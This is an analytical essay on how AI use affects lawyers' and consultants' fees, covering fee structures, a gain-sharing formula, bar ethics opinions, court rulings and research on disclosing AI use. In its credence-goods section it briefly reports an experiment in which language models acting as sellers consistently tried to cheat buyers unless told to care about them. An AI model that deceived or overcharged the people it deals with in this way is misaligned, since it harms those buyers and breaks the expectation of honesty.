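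The economists' explanation is that clients read an hourly bid as a sign of a slow lawyer. Lawyers who expect to finish quickly can offer attractive fixed fees, so they stop bidding by the hour. Clients then suspect that the remaining hourly bidders are slower than average, so the quickest of them have reason to switch too, and this continues until only fixed bids can win.

AI should strengthen this process. Counting only her time and the tool, the solo lawyer must charge at least $450 to do the contract review with AI and $1,000 to do it by hand. With AI, she can underbid any lawyer who works by hand and still make a profit, and the client gets a lower price without knowing anything about her software.

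Outside the auctions, 87% of a random sample of 319 Dutch law offices advertised only hourly fees, possibly because a client who approaches lawyers one at a time rarely has a fixed bid to compare with an hourly one. The auction clients' preference for fixed fees also fits Choi's account, because they had little experience of reading legal bills. Their preference is weaker evidence of what a corporation with fifty in-house lawyers would choose.

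### How the alternatives compare

The table shows how other fees would affect the solo lawyer with time to spare. For comparison, under ordinary hourly billing, manual work is worth $4,000 to her and honest AI use is worth $2,150.

| Fee | Worth to her by hand | Worth to her with AI, billed honestly | Client pays if she uses AI | Her gain from skipping the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $3,700 | $3,700 | $4,250 | $3,700 | $100 |
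| $400 an hour, capped at $3,000 | $3,000 | $2,150 | $1,600 | −$300 |
| $400 an hour, capped at $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,150 | $1,600 | −$300 |
| $900 for each AI-assisted hour | $4,000 | $4,150 | $3,600 | −$800 |
| $400 an hour plus a $50 technology charge | $4,000 | $2,200 | $1,650 | −$300 |

Any flat fee between $3,450 and $4,000 that ethics rules allow leaves both lawyer and client better off than manual work at the hourly rate. If part of the job is unpredictable, the parties can agree on a fixed price for the standard review and an hourly rate for disorganized schedules, much as in the Dutch mixed bids.

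**Cap.** Only a low cap encourages AI use. At $3,000, she still does better by working slowly, and she could pad an AI-assisted bill by $1,400 before reaching the cap. A $2,000 cap works like a client's refusal to pay for more than five hours. Using AI then pays better, but a difficult contract may get too little attention.

A higher hourly rate gives her the strongest reason to check the output, because she earns $900 for the hour that checking takes. It is also the easiest fee to abuse, because she could work ten hours by hand, call them AI-assisted and bill $9,000. So the client also needs an overall cap, and an obvious choice would be $4,000, the old price of the job.

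**Separate technology charge.** Passing on the tool's $50 cost barely affects the choice of a lawyer with time to spare, because she mainly loses the six hours she no longer bills. It makes the difference only for a lawyer with a queue of work, whom using AI would otherwise leave $50 worse off. To persuade the lawyer with time to spare, the charge would have to be $1,850, which would in effect be a flat fee. Software vendors are at least making the real cost easier to trace to a job. According to Casefleet's *Legal AI pricing, rate limits and overages* (2026), LexisNexis now lists prices per use for some of its AI features, and the legal software company Legora charges for its top product by consumption.

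**Value or outcome price.** Tying the fee to a result gives the lawyer a reason to use AI and to care whether the work is good, but she may still stop too early. In an example from Choi, a lawyer who receives a third of the recovery could raise a settlement by $24,000 with 50 more hours of work. She would earn $8,000, but she could earn $10,000 by spending those hours on another case, so she settles. If AI cut the 50 hours to 20, the time would be worth only $4,000 elsewhere and she would keep working on the first case. She would lose that reason to continue if AI sped up the other case just as much, because each hour she spent there would then earn more.

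Outcome prices are also hard to set. 李 reports that Thomas Lah of TSIA, a trade association for technology services, thinks a firm should first know what delivering the result will cost, whether it can agree with the client beforehand on what counts as finished, and what the client spends on the problem now.

Under a monthly **subscription**, AI cuts the lawyer's cost for an additional review from $1,000 to $450, including her time and software, so she can afford to cover more requests. But she earns nothing extra for that review and may put it off, so the contract should state how quickly she will respond and roughly how much work the fee includes.

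### Do flat fees reward careless work?

In the table, the flat-fee lawyer gains $100 by skipping the check. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports a large laboratory experiment that helps to show how often sellers give in to that kind of temptation and what stops them.

In the experiment, 936 students played buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the seller knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only the small problem, while an expensive one cost 6 points and solved either. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer. Sellers could overcharge by billing for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one, or under-provide by giving the cheap treatment to a buyer with a big problem.

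Dulleck and colleagues then varied the rules. Under liability, the seller had to solve the problem. Under verifiability, the buyer could see which treatment the seller had provided and paid its price. In some markets, buyers could also recognize sellers from earlier rounds (reputation) or choose among four of them (competition). Efficiency in the table is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

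| Market | Under-provision | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
| Liability | Impossible | 75% | 84% |
| Reputation only | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition only | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 36% | Impossible | 46% |

These results support the objection to flat fees. When nothing stopped sellers from under-providing, they did it in more than half of the cases where the buyer had a big problem. But a lawyer who bills by the hour can also under-provide by skipping the check, and then overcharge by billing for it anyway. Even in the market with no safeguards, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

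Verifiability is the closest match to an itemized bill. It let buyers see what they had received but not what they had needed, and on its own it did not help. It worked better when buyers could also remember sellers and take their business elsewhere, which is how Choi says experienced companies discipline their law firms. Even then, efficiency was far lower than with liability.

Liability is therefore the best reply to the objection, but it was certain in the experiment, and a malpractice claim is much less so. A 1% chance of paying for a $10,000 mistake is an expected loss of $100, which was just enough to cancel her gain from skipping the check. If only a quarter of such mistakes are discovered, her expected loss falls to $25, and skipping the check is profitable again.

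A client can discourage the lawyer from skipping the check by having some reviews redone. Suppose the client pays a second lawyer $1,600 to redo one in twenty AI-assisted reviews, which averages $80 per review. If the second lawyer can always tell when the check was skipped, the first lawyer is better off checking as long as being caught would cost her more than $2,000. Losing a regular client could easily cost her that much. The client saves $300 on each review under the $3,700 flat fee, so it is still $220 ahead after paying the second lawyer.

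Reputation alone had little effect in the experiment, partly because a buyer with a small problem could not find out whether the seller would have mistreated a big one. Reputation should work better when a client rechecks some of the work and so learns which lawyers to trust.

When firms let AI do most of a job, the software makes choices that a conscientious person used to make. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a similar market for a single round with language models as sellers. Without liability, the models consistently tried to cheat buyers unless their instructions told them to care about others. Human sellers could also delegate to a model and choose its goal. When buyers could see that goal, sellers whose models put the joint benefit first won the business, and the market worked very well even without liability. The improvement disappeared when the goal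 was hidden. A law firm could likewise show clients its instructions to its AI, such as to flag every doubtful clause even if that slows the review. Models have changed a lot since that experiment, so its finding about openness is more likely to hold today than its finding about the models' dishonesty.

### A gain-sharing contract

Gain-sharing combines some of the flat fee's reward for speed with some of the hourly fee's reward for care. The client pays for the actual hours plus a share of the hours saved. The parties measure the saving against reference hours, an agreed estimate of how long the job would take without AI:

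fee = r × h + s × r × (H − h)

Here r is the hourly rate, h the actual hours, H the reference hours and s the lawyer's share of the saving. With ten reference hours and four actual ones, the saving is worth $2,400 at her rate. The lawyer with time to spare needs at least 77% of it to make up the $1,850 she loses through honest AI use, while a lawyer with a queue of clients needs only about 2%. If the reference hours are accurate, the smallest share that works is

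s = 1 − v/r + k / (r × (H − h))

where v is the value of a freed hour and k the cost of the tool. At v = $250 it comes to 40%. Small savings require a larger share, because she has to recover the cost of the tool from fewer hours. If AI saved only 1.2 hours of the ten, the lawyer with time to spare would need 85%.

If they agree on 80%, the client pays $3,520, $480 less than for manual work, and the lawyer is $70 better off. The same contract is easier to explain as a fixed fee of $3,200 plus $80 an hour. Shepherd and Cloud analyze fees of this kind in an appendix and note that governments have long used them to buy equipment. In their example, a lawyer receives $21,000 plus a quarter of her $200 hourly cost, or $26,000 for 100 hours.

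The lower hourly payment weakens the temptations to inflate hours and to skip the check. If she bills ten hours after working four, she gains $480 instead of $2,400. Skipping the one-hour check gains her $20, compared with $100 under a flat fee, so a 0.2% chance of a $10,000 mistake is enough to cancel the gain.

The drawback is that the professional has less reason to invest in better tools. The client reimburses $80 of the $100 that each hour costs her, so she bears only a fifth of the cost of her time. By Shepherd and Cloud's reasoning, she will buy a tool only if it saves time worth more than five times its price. She would buy the $50 tool because it saves $600 of her time. She would refuse one that cost $150 and saved the same six hours, although it would still create $450 of value.

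Inflated reference hours can wipe out the client's saving. Each extra reference hour adds $320 to the fee, and at 11.5 hours the client pays $4,000, the same as before AI. If the lawyer persuades the client that the review used to take sixteen hours, the fee is $5,440, which is 36% more than the old price, even though she worked only four hours and billed them accurately. The risk is much smaller if the client agrees to a small share. At 10%, the reference would have to reach 64 hours before the fee got back to $4,000.

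The lawyer's past bills are a poor basis for the estimate because they include any past padding. An average of pre-AI bills from several firms is better because no single lawyer can raise it much. The parties should set the estimate before the work starts and keep it unchanged for the length of the contract, because lowering it each time she works quickly would bring back the ratchet effect. The estimate also needs an end date, because after a few years hardly anyone will do the review by hand and the reference hours will no longer reflect how the work is done.

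The client also has to judge the lawyer's share without knowing how busy she is. A lawyer with plenty of other work can claim to have spare time and ask for 77%, which would leave her $1,800 better off than manual work, when $50 would have been enough. Asking two or three lawyers to bid on the share is probably the simplest defense.

### Firms that have changed how they charge

Crosby, a law firm built around AI, charges by the document. According to LexisNexis (2025), the firm estimates in advance how long each piece of work will take and returns contracts in under an hour. Sacra puts the typical fee at around $400 per contract. The solo lawyer would lose money at that price on a four-hour review, which costs her $450, so Crosby's pricing depends on simpler contracts or much less human time. About 30 lawyers work alongside the firm's AI agents. One of the lawyers told Forbes that at his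 previous firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, he might have got what he wanted from ChatGPT with more prompting, but he had hours to bill and deadlines to meet. This is one person's account of a former employer, but it broadly matches the underuse that the arithmetic predicts.

Crosby is also a good test of the worry about quality. According to *Crosby Is Building the Agentic Law Firm of the Future*, published by its investor Bain Capital Ventures, the long-term goal is to bring the minutes a lawyer spends on each page as close to zero as possible. A senior lawyer still reviews and signs off on the work, and Crosby delivers it through a licensed law firm, so a client has someone to hold responsible. Bain Capital Ventures also claims that better AI improves the economics for both sides. Under a fixed price per contract, though, the firm keeps the saving unless it lowers the price, and the client gains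 mainly in speed.

Norm Ai, a software company connected with the law firm Norm Law, advertises prices tied to outcomes rather than hours. *Norm Ai's $1.2B Legal AI Gambit* (Thomson, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1.2 billion in July 2026. In *Show Me the Incentives*, Harrington expects firms like these to take particular kinds of routine work from large firms but doubts that they will replace the large firms.

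Large firms have spent heavily on AI, but that does not mean they have changed how they charge. Kirkland & Ellis, the first law firm to earn more than $10 billion in a year, is putting $500 million into its own AI platform, according to LawFuel's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Bet Isn’t About Speed* (2026). An investment that size gives a firm a reason to move away from hourly billing, since it would otherwise pay for the software and then bill fewer hours because of it.

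Consulting clients are demanding savings from Accenture and the four largest accounting firms, The Irish Times reports in *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026). Malik (2026) reports in *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI* that Indian technology firms are signing more contracts that pay for results. In January 2026, McKinsey and Amazon's cloud business set up a joint group that charges by results for corporate transformations worth more than $1 billion.

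Outcome-based contracts are still rare. According to TSIA figures cited by 李, outcome-based fees make up 3% of professional-services revenue on average, and more than half of firms earn nothing from them. In a mid-2026 survey by HFS Research, 76% of corporate buyers were open to paying by results or sharing gains, but only 5% had signed a contract to do so. Another 36% still paid for time and materials. The lack of a baseline probably explains part of the gap, since TSIA also found that fewer than 10% of firms record how the client is performing before a project begins.

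## Billing time when AI did part of the work

A lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only the hours she worked. It is less clear what she may charge for checking the AI's output, for learning to use the tool or for the software itself. Lawyers disagree about whether a flat fee can stay the same once AI does much of the work.

Law has the most developed rules on these questions. Consultants and freelancers depend mainly on their contracts, but a consultant who bills by the hour and invoices hours she didn't work breaks her contract just as a lawyer would.

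American lawyers follow the rules of their own state, and most states model theirs on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Model Rule 1.5 forbids a lawyer to agree on, charge or collect an unreasonable fee. It lists eight factors for judging a fee, including the time and labor required, the skill needed, the usual local fee and the result. The ABA's ethics committee issues formal opinions on how the rules apply, which state regulators and courts often consult but do not have to follow.

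### Billing only the hours worked

The committee set out the basic rule in Formal Opinion 93-379 (1993), using three examples. In the first, a lawyer appears in court for three clients on the same day and spends four hours there, the same time that any one of the clients would have required alone. In the second, a lawyer takes a six-hour flight for one client and spends five of those hours working for another. In the third, a client asks a question that the lawyer has already researched for somebody else.

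The committee concluded that the lawyer at the courthouse can bill four hours, not twelve, and the lawyer on the plane six, not eleven. The lawyer with the old research cannot bill a second client for hours the first client paid for. When a client has agreed to pay for time, the client should get the benefit of any time saved.

These examples also apply to AI. If an AI agent spends an hour reading a supply contract while the lawyer drafts a lease for another client, she has worked one hour, as on the plane, and can't bill both clients for it. If she spends five hours writing detailed instructions for reviewing supply contracts and reuses them for the next client in ten minutes, that client owes her for ten minutes.

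The drawback of the rule on reused work is that an hourly lawyer cannot spread those five hours over all the clients who later benefit from them. But the committee allows her to tell the client how efficient the work was and ask for extra pay. The gain-sharing contract described earlier therefore appears compatible with the rule, because the client agrees to pay for a share of the hours saved and the invoice shows them as saved rather than worked.

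Opinion 93-379 also covers hours a lawyer worked unnecessarily. If she has finished checking a draft and rereads the contract twice more to lengthen the bill, her time record is accurate, but she has not earned the fee for that extra time.

### Checking, learning and software

In July 2024 the committee applied these principles to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which also covers when a lawyer must tell the client about AI use. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, summarizes the opinion's main billing example. A lawyer who drafts a pleading in fifteen minutes with AI may charge for those fifteen minutes and for the time she spends reviewing it. If the review takes forty-five minutes, she bills one hour, even if the pleading used to take three.

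The committee made checking time chargeable, so lawyers are still paid for being careful with AI-assisted work, which is the main advantage of hourly billing. The opinion sets no limit on checking, so the general test of reasonableness applies. A lawyer could easily defend an hour spent comparing the output with the contract, but six hours would be harder to justify unless the output was full of mistakes. Even then, a client might ask why the lawyer hadn't abandoned the draft sooner.

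Under Opinion 512, a lawyer may not charge a client for time spent learning a tool that she will regularly use for clients, because keeping up her skills is part of her job. If a client asks for a particular tool that she doesn't know, she may bill for learning it, but she and the client should agree on that beforehand, preferably in writing.

For software, the committee distinguished between overhead and expenses for a particular client. Overhead is the general cost of running a practice, such as rent and insurance, which the hourly rate is supposed to cover. An AI grammar checker built into a word processor is overhead. If an outside company charges the lawyer each time she uses its AI to review a client's contracts, she can ordinarily bill the client for what she paid. As Josten notes, she has to explain the basis for any such charge to the client beforehand.

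A firm that builds its own AI system has no outside invoice to pass on. Opinion 93-379 allowed firms to bill photocopying and other in-house services at direct cost plus a reasonable share of related overhead, unless the client had agreed to something else. That formula worked well for photocopies but is much harder to apply to a system like Kirkland & Ellis's, where most of the $500 million goes to development and the cost of one more contract review may be tiny. The firm would probably do better negotiating a price with the client than calculating a cost per use.

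The distinction also means that a vendor's pricing can determine whether the lawyer or the client pays. A $500 monthly subscription is overhead, even if the lawyer uses it for ten reviews a month. If the vendor charges $50 a review instead, her costs are the same, but she can ask the client to pay them. As more legal software moves to charging by use, more of its cost may end up on clients' bills.

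### Can a flat fee stay the same?

The most disputed passage of Opinion 512 concerns flat fees. The committee wrote that if AI lets a lawyer finish much more quickly, "it may be unreasonable" to charge the same flat fee as before. In support, it quoted a Maryland disciplinary case, but that case held that a fee is unreasonable if the lawyer did hardly anything to earn it, which is rather different from doing the whole job quickly.

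Critics object that a flat fee is supposed to reward efficiency. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* quotes the immigration lawyer Greg Siskind, who compares legal work to cars. He says that buyers care about the car, not how many robots built it, and that nobody expects the government to make a manufacturer cut its price because automation lowered its costs. Competition is supposed to bring the price down, and Siskind asks why law should be different.

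If the only reasonable flat fee for the solo lawyer's contract review were her hourly rate times the four hours she works with AI, she would receive $1,600, the same as under honest hourly billing, and would again have no reason to use AI. But the committee wrote only that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable, not that the fee has to match the hours. She could cut her flat fee by up to $550 and still do at least as well with AI as without it.

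Josten also objects that a client who agreed to a flat fee could later regret it, point to how quickly the lawyer finished and ask for money back. The flat fee would then work like a capped one, as it does under shadow billing, and the lawyer would carry the risk of a long job without the reward for a short one. The wording of Rule 1.5 leaves room for such a claim, because it applies when a lawyer collects a fee as well as when she agrees on it.

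His other main argument is weaker. He thinks judging fees by time would entitle a lawyer who wrote a will by hand to charge more than one who used a computer. But the rule refers to the time and labor *required*, and a will doesn't require handwriting.

LLRX also argues that the ABA's position hurts people who can't afford a lawyer, because small firms that use AI for routine work could serve them more cheaply. But a lawyer who keeps her old flat fee isn't charging less, so low-income clients gain only if competition brings the fee down or she uses the freed time to take on more of them. The point about small firms is stronger, because they rely more on flat fees to attract clients, so doubt about those fees affects them more than it affects large firms that bill by the hour.

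The best answer to Siskind is that a car buyer can compare cars, while someone who needs a contract review often sees one lawyer, hears one price and cannot tell how much work the job needs. If the lawyer justifies a $4,000 quote by saying that such reviews take ten hours, but expects to spend four, a client who accepts has agreed to the price on a false basis. A later review of the fee may be that client's only protection.

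That argument is much weaker when the client knew that the lawyer would use AI and could have hired another. Josten suggests that firms state in the engagement letter that they intend to use the most advanced technology they can competently handle, and that the client should assume so unless it instructs otherwise. He was writing for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI software, but the advice is still sensible. A client who signs that letter and accepts a flat fee has little reason to complain that the work was fast.

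### Virginia's answer

Virginia has sided with the lawyer. In July 2025, the state bar asked the Supreme Court of Virginia to approve an opinion on AI and fees. That August, the Daily Record (2025) described the opinion as already adopted, but the court did not approve it until November 24. The opinion took effect immediately, according to the Virginia State Bar's *Supreme Court of Virginia Amends Rules 1:15, 1A:9* (2025).

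The court's approval gives the new opinion more weight than an ABA opinion has. In a course handout, the Virginia law firm Allen & Allen (2019) noted that an earlier opinion on fees, approved by the same court, "has the effect of law." The new one presumably does too, though only for lawyers under Virginia's rules.

The final text of the Supreme Court of Virginia's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025) changes the guidance on every kind of fee except time-based fees, which "can only be based on the actual time spent." Charging the same non-hourly fee with AI as without it is "not per se unreasonable," and neither the time spent nor the choice of tools should decide whether the fee is reasonable. The same principles may apply to other technology that saves as much time. The opinion refers to "contrary views" without naming the ABA.

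The reasoning is based on the factors in Rule 1.5. AI reduces the time and labor required, but the same line of the rule also lists skill and difficulty, which may increase because the lawyer has to know when to use the tool, how to instruct it and how to recognize a mistake. Her experience and the result still count. The court accepted that market prices might fall over time, but held that the rule should not force a lawyer to give up all the benefit of working faster while clients still get value from her work.

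Skill in instructing an AI tool may not justify much of a fee, because about ten minutes of training raised law students' exam grades in Chen and Bao's experiment. Spotting a clause that the AI misread is easier to justify charging for, because it takes legal knowledge that the client would have paid for before AI. The market argument depends on how easily clients can compare prices. Clients in the Dutch auctions had several bids to compare, but most people hiring a lawyer don't.

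Virginia's rule also considers the fee customarily charged in the area for similar work, which should limit how long an old price can last. While most local lawyers charge $4,000 for a contract review, the solo lawyer's $4,000 fee looks normal. If her competitors drop to $2,000, this factor counts against her, regardless of how many hours she worked.

A separate part of Virginia's rule protects clients somewhat by requiring a lawyer to explain her fee adequately. The Supreme Court of Virginia thought this could be particularly important when a tool has greatly reduced her hours, because the client may need to hear why her experience and technical skill still justify the price. But the explanation comes from the person who benefits from it, and a client with no other quotes can't do much to test it.

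The ABA and Virginia opinions are closer than the argument between their supporters suggests. A fee that "may be unreasonable" can also be "not per se unreasonable," and a lawyer could satisfy both opinions by telling the client about AI and sharing some of the saving. But a disciplinary committee that follows the ABA would treat a sharp drop in hours as a reason to question the fee, while one in Virginia would need some other reason as well. Virginia's approach is better for a company that buys legal work regularly and knows about AI, because it still rewards lawyers for working faster and the company can protect its own interests. The ABA's extra scrutiny is worthwhile for someone who hires a lawyer once in ten years.

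### Where other bars stand

Few other bars have taken a clear position on flat fees, partly because several wrote their guidance before the debate began. California's state bar advised in November 2023 that lawyers may charge for the time they spend writing prompts and editing output, but not for the time AI saves them. According to Internet For Lawyers, Florida's Advisory Opinion 24-1, approved in January 2024, forbids improper billing such as charging twice for the same work. Florida's bar also suggested that lawyers consider flat or contingent fees so that both lawyer and client would benefit from greater efficiency. This resembles Virginia's position, but it doesn't settle whether lawyers who use AI can keep charging the same fee.

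North Carolina's 2024 Formal Ethics Opinion 1 likewise bars lawyers from billing for hours that AI saved. It suggests a flat fee instead, provided the client consents and the fee is not clearly excessive. Maryland's ethics committees had not issued an opinion by August 2025, according to The Daily Record.

Bays, who directs the Oklahoma Bar Association's practice advice program, called Virginia's opinion timely and thoughtful in *Virginia's New Ethics Guidance*, but reminded readers that it applies only to Virginia lawyers. Her article shows interest in the opinion, but Oklahoma has no matching rule, and lawyers there can't rely on the article as a ruling. The ABA's view could still be used against a lawyer outside Virginia who keeps her old flat fee.

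### What courts have decided

Courts usually consider how AI should affect legal bills when the loser of a lawsuit has to pay the winner's legal costs. The loser then has an incentive to argue that AI should have reduced those costs. So far in 2026, judges have not accepted this argument.

The leading American decision is *Flux Drive Inc. v. Rong* (McHugh, 2026), which a federal appeals court in Denver issued on October 30. Flux Drive, which makes equipment for industrial motors, had sued several people in Colorado for allegedly passing its trade secrets to a Chinese manufacturer. The trial court dismissed the claims against an Illinois couple and their firm because it had no jurisdiction over them. A Colorado statute entitles defendants to their legal fees when that happens, and the trial court awarded the couple and their firm the full amount they asked for.

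Colliander (2026), in *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan* ("Demanded an AI Discount on the Legal Bill"), puts that award at $114,663. Law360's *10th Circ. Backs Fee Award In Trade Secret Fight* reports that a later award for further work brought the total to $183,000. Flux Drive argued on appeal that the defendants' lawyers had used AI and that their bill should have been lower. The defendants replied that the lawyers had checked all the AI-assisted research and that Flux Drive could not identify any inflated entries.

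All three appeals judges sided with the defendants. According to Colliander, they accepted that AI can reduce the hours a case needs and therefore the fee. But lawyers have a duty to verify the cases they cite, and whoever claims that a bill is inflated has to prove it. Flux Drive had offered no evidence. The ruling is consistent with the same court's order in February that a lawyer pay the other side $1,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

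The burden of proof may be the most important part of the decision. An invoice alone seldom reveals padding, so someone in Flux Drive's position would need better evidence, such as the software's usage logs or the same firm's bills for similar work. The ruling leaves room for such evidence but rejects the assumption that a lawyer who used AI must have billed too much.

Lee (2026), in *AI and Legal Costs*, reports that a party in the Patents Court asked an English judge to apply the same idea in advance. The party wanted the defendant's disclosure budget cut because AI should make the work cheaper. Disclosure, the English equivalent of American discovery, involves searching large numbers of documents, a task where AI might be expected to save a lot. Mr Justice Richards declined to cut the budget on that basis, for reasons that Lee compares to those of the court in Denver.

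A second English ruling concerned the cost of the software itself. In *Foster and Hitchens v Wargrave on Thames Housing Association*, decided on November 19, 2026, two tenants in their seventies had represented themselves and overturned an order that could have led to them losing their home. They could not afford a lawyer, so they had borrowed money from a relative to pay for a legal AI tool that cost £124 a month. They asked the housing association to repay the full £1,488 for the year.

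Rose (2026), in *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*, reports that Mr Justice Sweeting rejected the association's argument that the subscription was overhead. The judge saw no need for a special rule for AI and applied the ordinary test of whether the expense belonged to this case and was reasonable and proportionate. The tenants had bought the tool only for the case, it was a specialist legal product and not a free chatbot, and it had helped them present a careful argument. He added that it would be odd if lawyers could use AI in a case and people without lawyers could not.

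Rose notes that the judge warned such subscriptions will not always be recoverable. A law firm would have a weaker claim than the tenants because it keeps its subscription from one case to the next. The ABA drew much the same distinction between overhead and a client's own expenses. According to Lee, the court also substantially reduced what the tenants could claim for their own time.

The clearest judicial support for an AI discount comes from an older Canadian case. In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* (2018), an Ontario judge reducing a costs claim questioned the charge for legal research and remarked that AI would have significantly cut the lawyers' preparation time. The judge also criticized other parts of the bill, so it is hard to say how much this point reduced the award. The decision also came years before generative AI could draft a legal argument. Another Ontario judge took a friendlier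 view of research costs that year in *Drummond v. Cadillac Fairview*, describing computer-assisted research as a necessity and looking forward to further advances in AI.

In a fee dispute in February 2024, a New York law firm that had won a case for a mother and her child with special needs cited ChatGPT to support its hourly rates. The judge called this "misbegotten at the jump" because ChatGPT was no guide to the rate for a particular lawyer in a niche field, Fortune (2024) reports. The ruling has no bearing on whether AI-assisted hours should cost less. A lawyer who wants to justify her rates still needs evidence of what clients pay.

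All of these decisions concern what one side of a lawsuit, or in the New York case a government agency, must pay the other. A client disputing her own lawyer's bill, by contrast, can rely on the engagement letter and may be able to ask for the lawyer's records before the dispute reaches a judge.

### One invoice, three ways

The solo lawyer in the earlier example charges $400 an hour and reviews the supply contract in four hours with AI instead of ten by hand. Suppose she spends half an hour instructing the tool, an hour checking its output, and two and a half hours correcting the draft and advising the client. The first invoice is correct and the second is padded. For the third invoice, suppose she also spent two hours learning the tool and pays for it by monthly subscription.

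| Line | Correct | Padded | Doubtful | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing the tool | 0.5 hours, $200 | 3 hours, $1,200 | 0.5 hours, $200 | Opinion 512: actual time, including time spent entering information |
| Checking the output | 1 hour, $400 | 2 hours, $800 | 1 hour, $400 | Opinion 512: time spent reviewing the draft is chargeable |
| Correcting and advising | 2.5 hours, $1,000 | 5 hours, $2,000 | 2.5 hours, $1,000 | Opinion 93-379: no more hours than she worked |
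| Learning the tool | None | None | 2 hours, $800 | Opinion 512: only if the client asked for this tool and agreed to pay |
| Software | $50 per-use charge | None | $50 share of subscription | Opinions 93-379 and 512: actual per-use cost is an expense, a subscription is overhead unless the client agreed otherwise |
| **Total** | **$1,650** | **$4,000** | **$2,450** | |

The padded invoice overstates every period of work and adds up to six hours that nobody worked. She left out the software charge because it might lead the client to ask about the hours. Virginia's opinion would not help her, since it protects only fees that don't depend on time.

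Judging the doubtful invoice requires the engagement letter. If the client required her to use its own contract platform and agreed to pay her to learn it, she can bill the $800. If she picked the tool herself and plans to use it for other clients, she must remove that charge. She must also remove the $50 unless the client agreed beforehand to share the cost of the subscription. The client owes between $1,600 and $2,450, depending on which of these charges are allowed.

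Rounding can inflate an otherwise correct invoice. If a professional sends the tool ten prompts in a day, spends a minute on each and records each one as a separate six-minute unit, she bills an hour for ten minutes of work. If she adds up the minutes first and rounds once, she bills two units, or 12 minutes.

If she had agreed on a flat fee, the invoice would have one line reading "Review of supply contract, $4,000." Whether she could keep it all would depend on Rule 1.5. In Virginia she probably could, if she had explained the fee and other local lawyers still charged about as much. Elsewhere, she would be safer charging the $3,700 fee from the earlier comparison and mentioning AI in the engagement letter. That fee would still leave both her and the client better off than manual work.

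She could also ignore AI, work ten hours by hand and send an accurate bill for $4,000. Neither ABA opinion clearly forbids this, so under the rule on actual time she can charge $4,000 for working slowly and $1,650 for doing the same kind of work quickly. Rule 1.5 could eventually close that gap because it takes into account how much time the job required, and ten hours will be difficult to justify once most lawyers need four. In Opinion 512, the committee called it only conceivable that lawyers will one day have to use AI to do some tasks competently.

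## What telling the client about AI costs the professional

An accurate invoice may leave the client unaware that AI did any of the work. The solo lawyer who reviews a supply contract for a flat $4,000 charges the same whether she spends ten hours on it by hand or four with AI, so she has to decide separately whether to mention it. If she does, the client may trust her less or want to pay less. If she doesn't and the client finds out, she could lose the client. Researchers have measured the harm from disclosing AI use many times, but there is much less evidence about the harm from being found out.

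### Why buyers pay for visible effort

People often judge how good something is by how much work it took. The psychologist Justin Kruger and three colleagues named this habit the effort heuristic in 2004. In one of their experiments, everyone read the same poem, but the researchers told some people that the poet had spent four hours on it and others eighteen. People who were told eighteen hours thought the poem was better and worth more money. Effort had more influence when quality was harder to judge.

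A client who can't tell whether the lawyer caught every dangerous clause in a contract may take ten hours of work as a sign that she did. That was reasonable when careful reading always took a long time.

Ryan Buell and Michael Norton showed in 2011 that sellers can raise the perceived value of a service by letting customers watch the work. On a mock travel website, some people waited in front of a plain progress bar, while others saw which sources the site was checking as it searched. People who saw the search valued the service more, and sometimes even preferred a slow site with a visible search to one that returned the same results instantly. Buell and Norton called this the labor illusion. But on a mock dating website, visible effort did not help when the matches were poor.

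A computer did the work in the travel experiment, so buyers don't object to paying for a machine's labor as such. But nobody expects a person to search hundreds of flights, whereas the lawyer's client probably expects her to read the contract and may feel that AI did work the fee was meant to pay her for.

### What AI use does to pay

*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on pay. Across 13 studies with 4,956 participants, people consistently paid workers less if the workers had used AI, a reduction called the AI pay penalty.

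*The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), an earlier version of the research, reports that the penalty appeared in every setup the team tried. Some participants considered a particular task and others a job in general, and the worker could be full-time, part-time or freelance. Participants set either a required payment or an optional bonus, by moving a slider, choosing from a list or typing a number. The penalty also remained when the researchers held the quality of the work constant, so participants weren't simply paying less for worse work.

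Nine of the eleven studies in that version were hypothetical, so participants' decisions did not affect anyone's pay. In the other two, participants set real bonuses for gig workers and still gave less to those who had used AI. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had used a language model on a task.

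Kim and colleagues attribute the penalty to two perceptions. Participants thought that workers who used AI had put in less effort, as the effort heuristic would predict, and had less agency. Agency here means being the source of the main intellectual or creative contribution. Workers who kept creative control of the core task avoided most of the penalty.

That finding is encouraging for the lawyer, whose most valuable contribution is deciding which clauses to fight over. But the client has to know that she made those decisions. According to The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, thinks managers who hear only that someone used AI assume the person contributed less. A client who reads "prepared with the help of AI" could easily assume the same.

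Firm contracts also reduce the penalty. In one study, participants cut pay less when the worker's contract made a cut harder to justify. An agreed flat fee should protect the lawyer in the same way, at least for the current job. If she mentions AI before they agree on a price, the client can ask for a discount. If she mentions it afterwards, the client still owes $4,000 but may feel misled and can seek a lower fee on the next job. A freelancer doesn't have this protection for a bonus that the client decides on after seeing the work.

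### What disclosure does to trust

A client can pay the agreed fee in full and still decide not to hire the lawyer again. The sociologist Oliver Schilke and the marketing researcher Martin Reimann measured the effect of disclosure on trust in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

| Who disclosed AI use | Who judged them | Fall in trust |
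|---|---|---|
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
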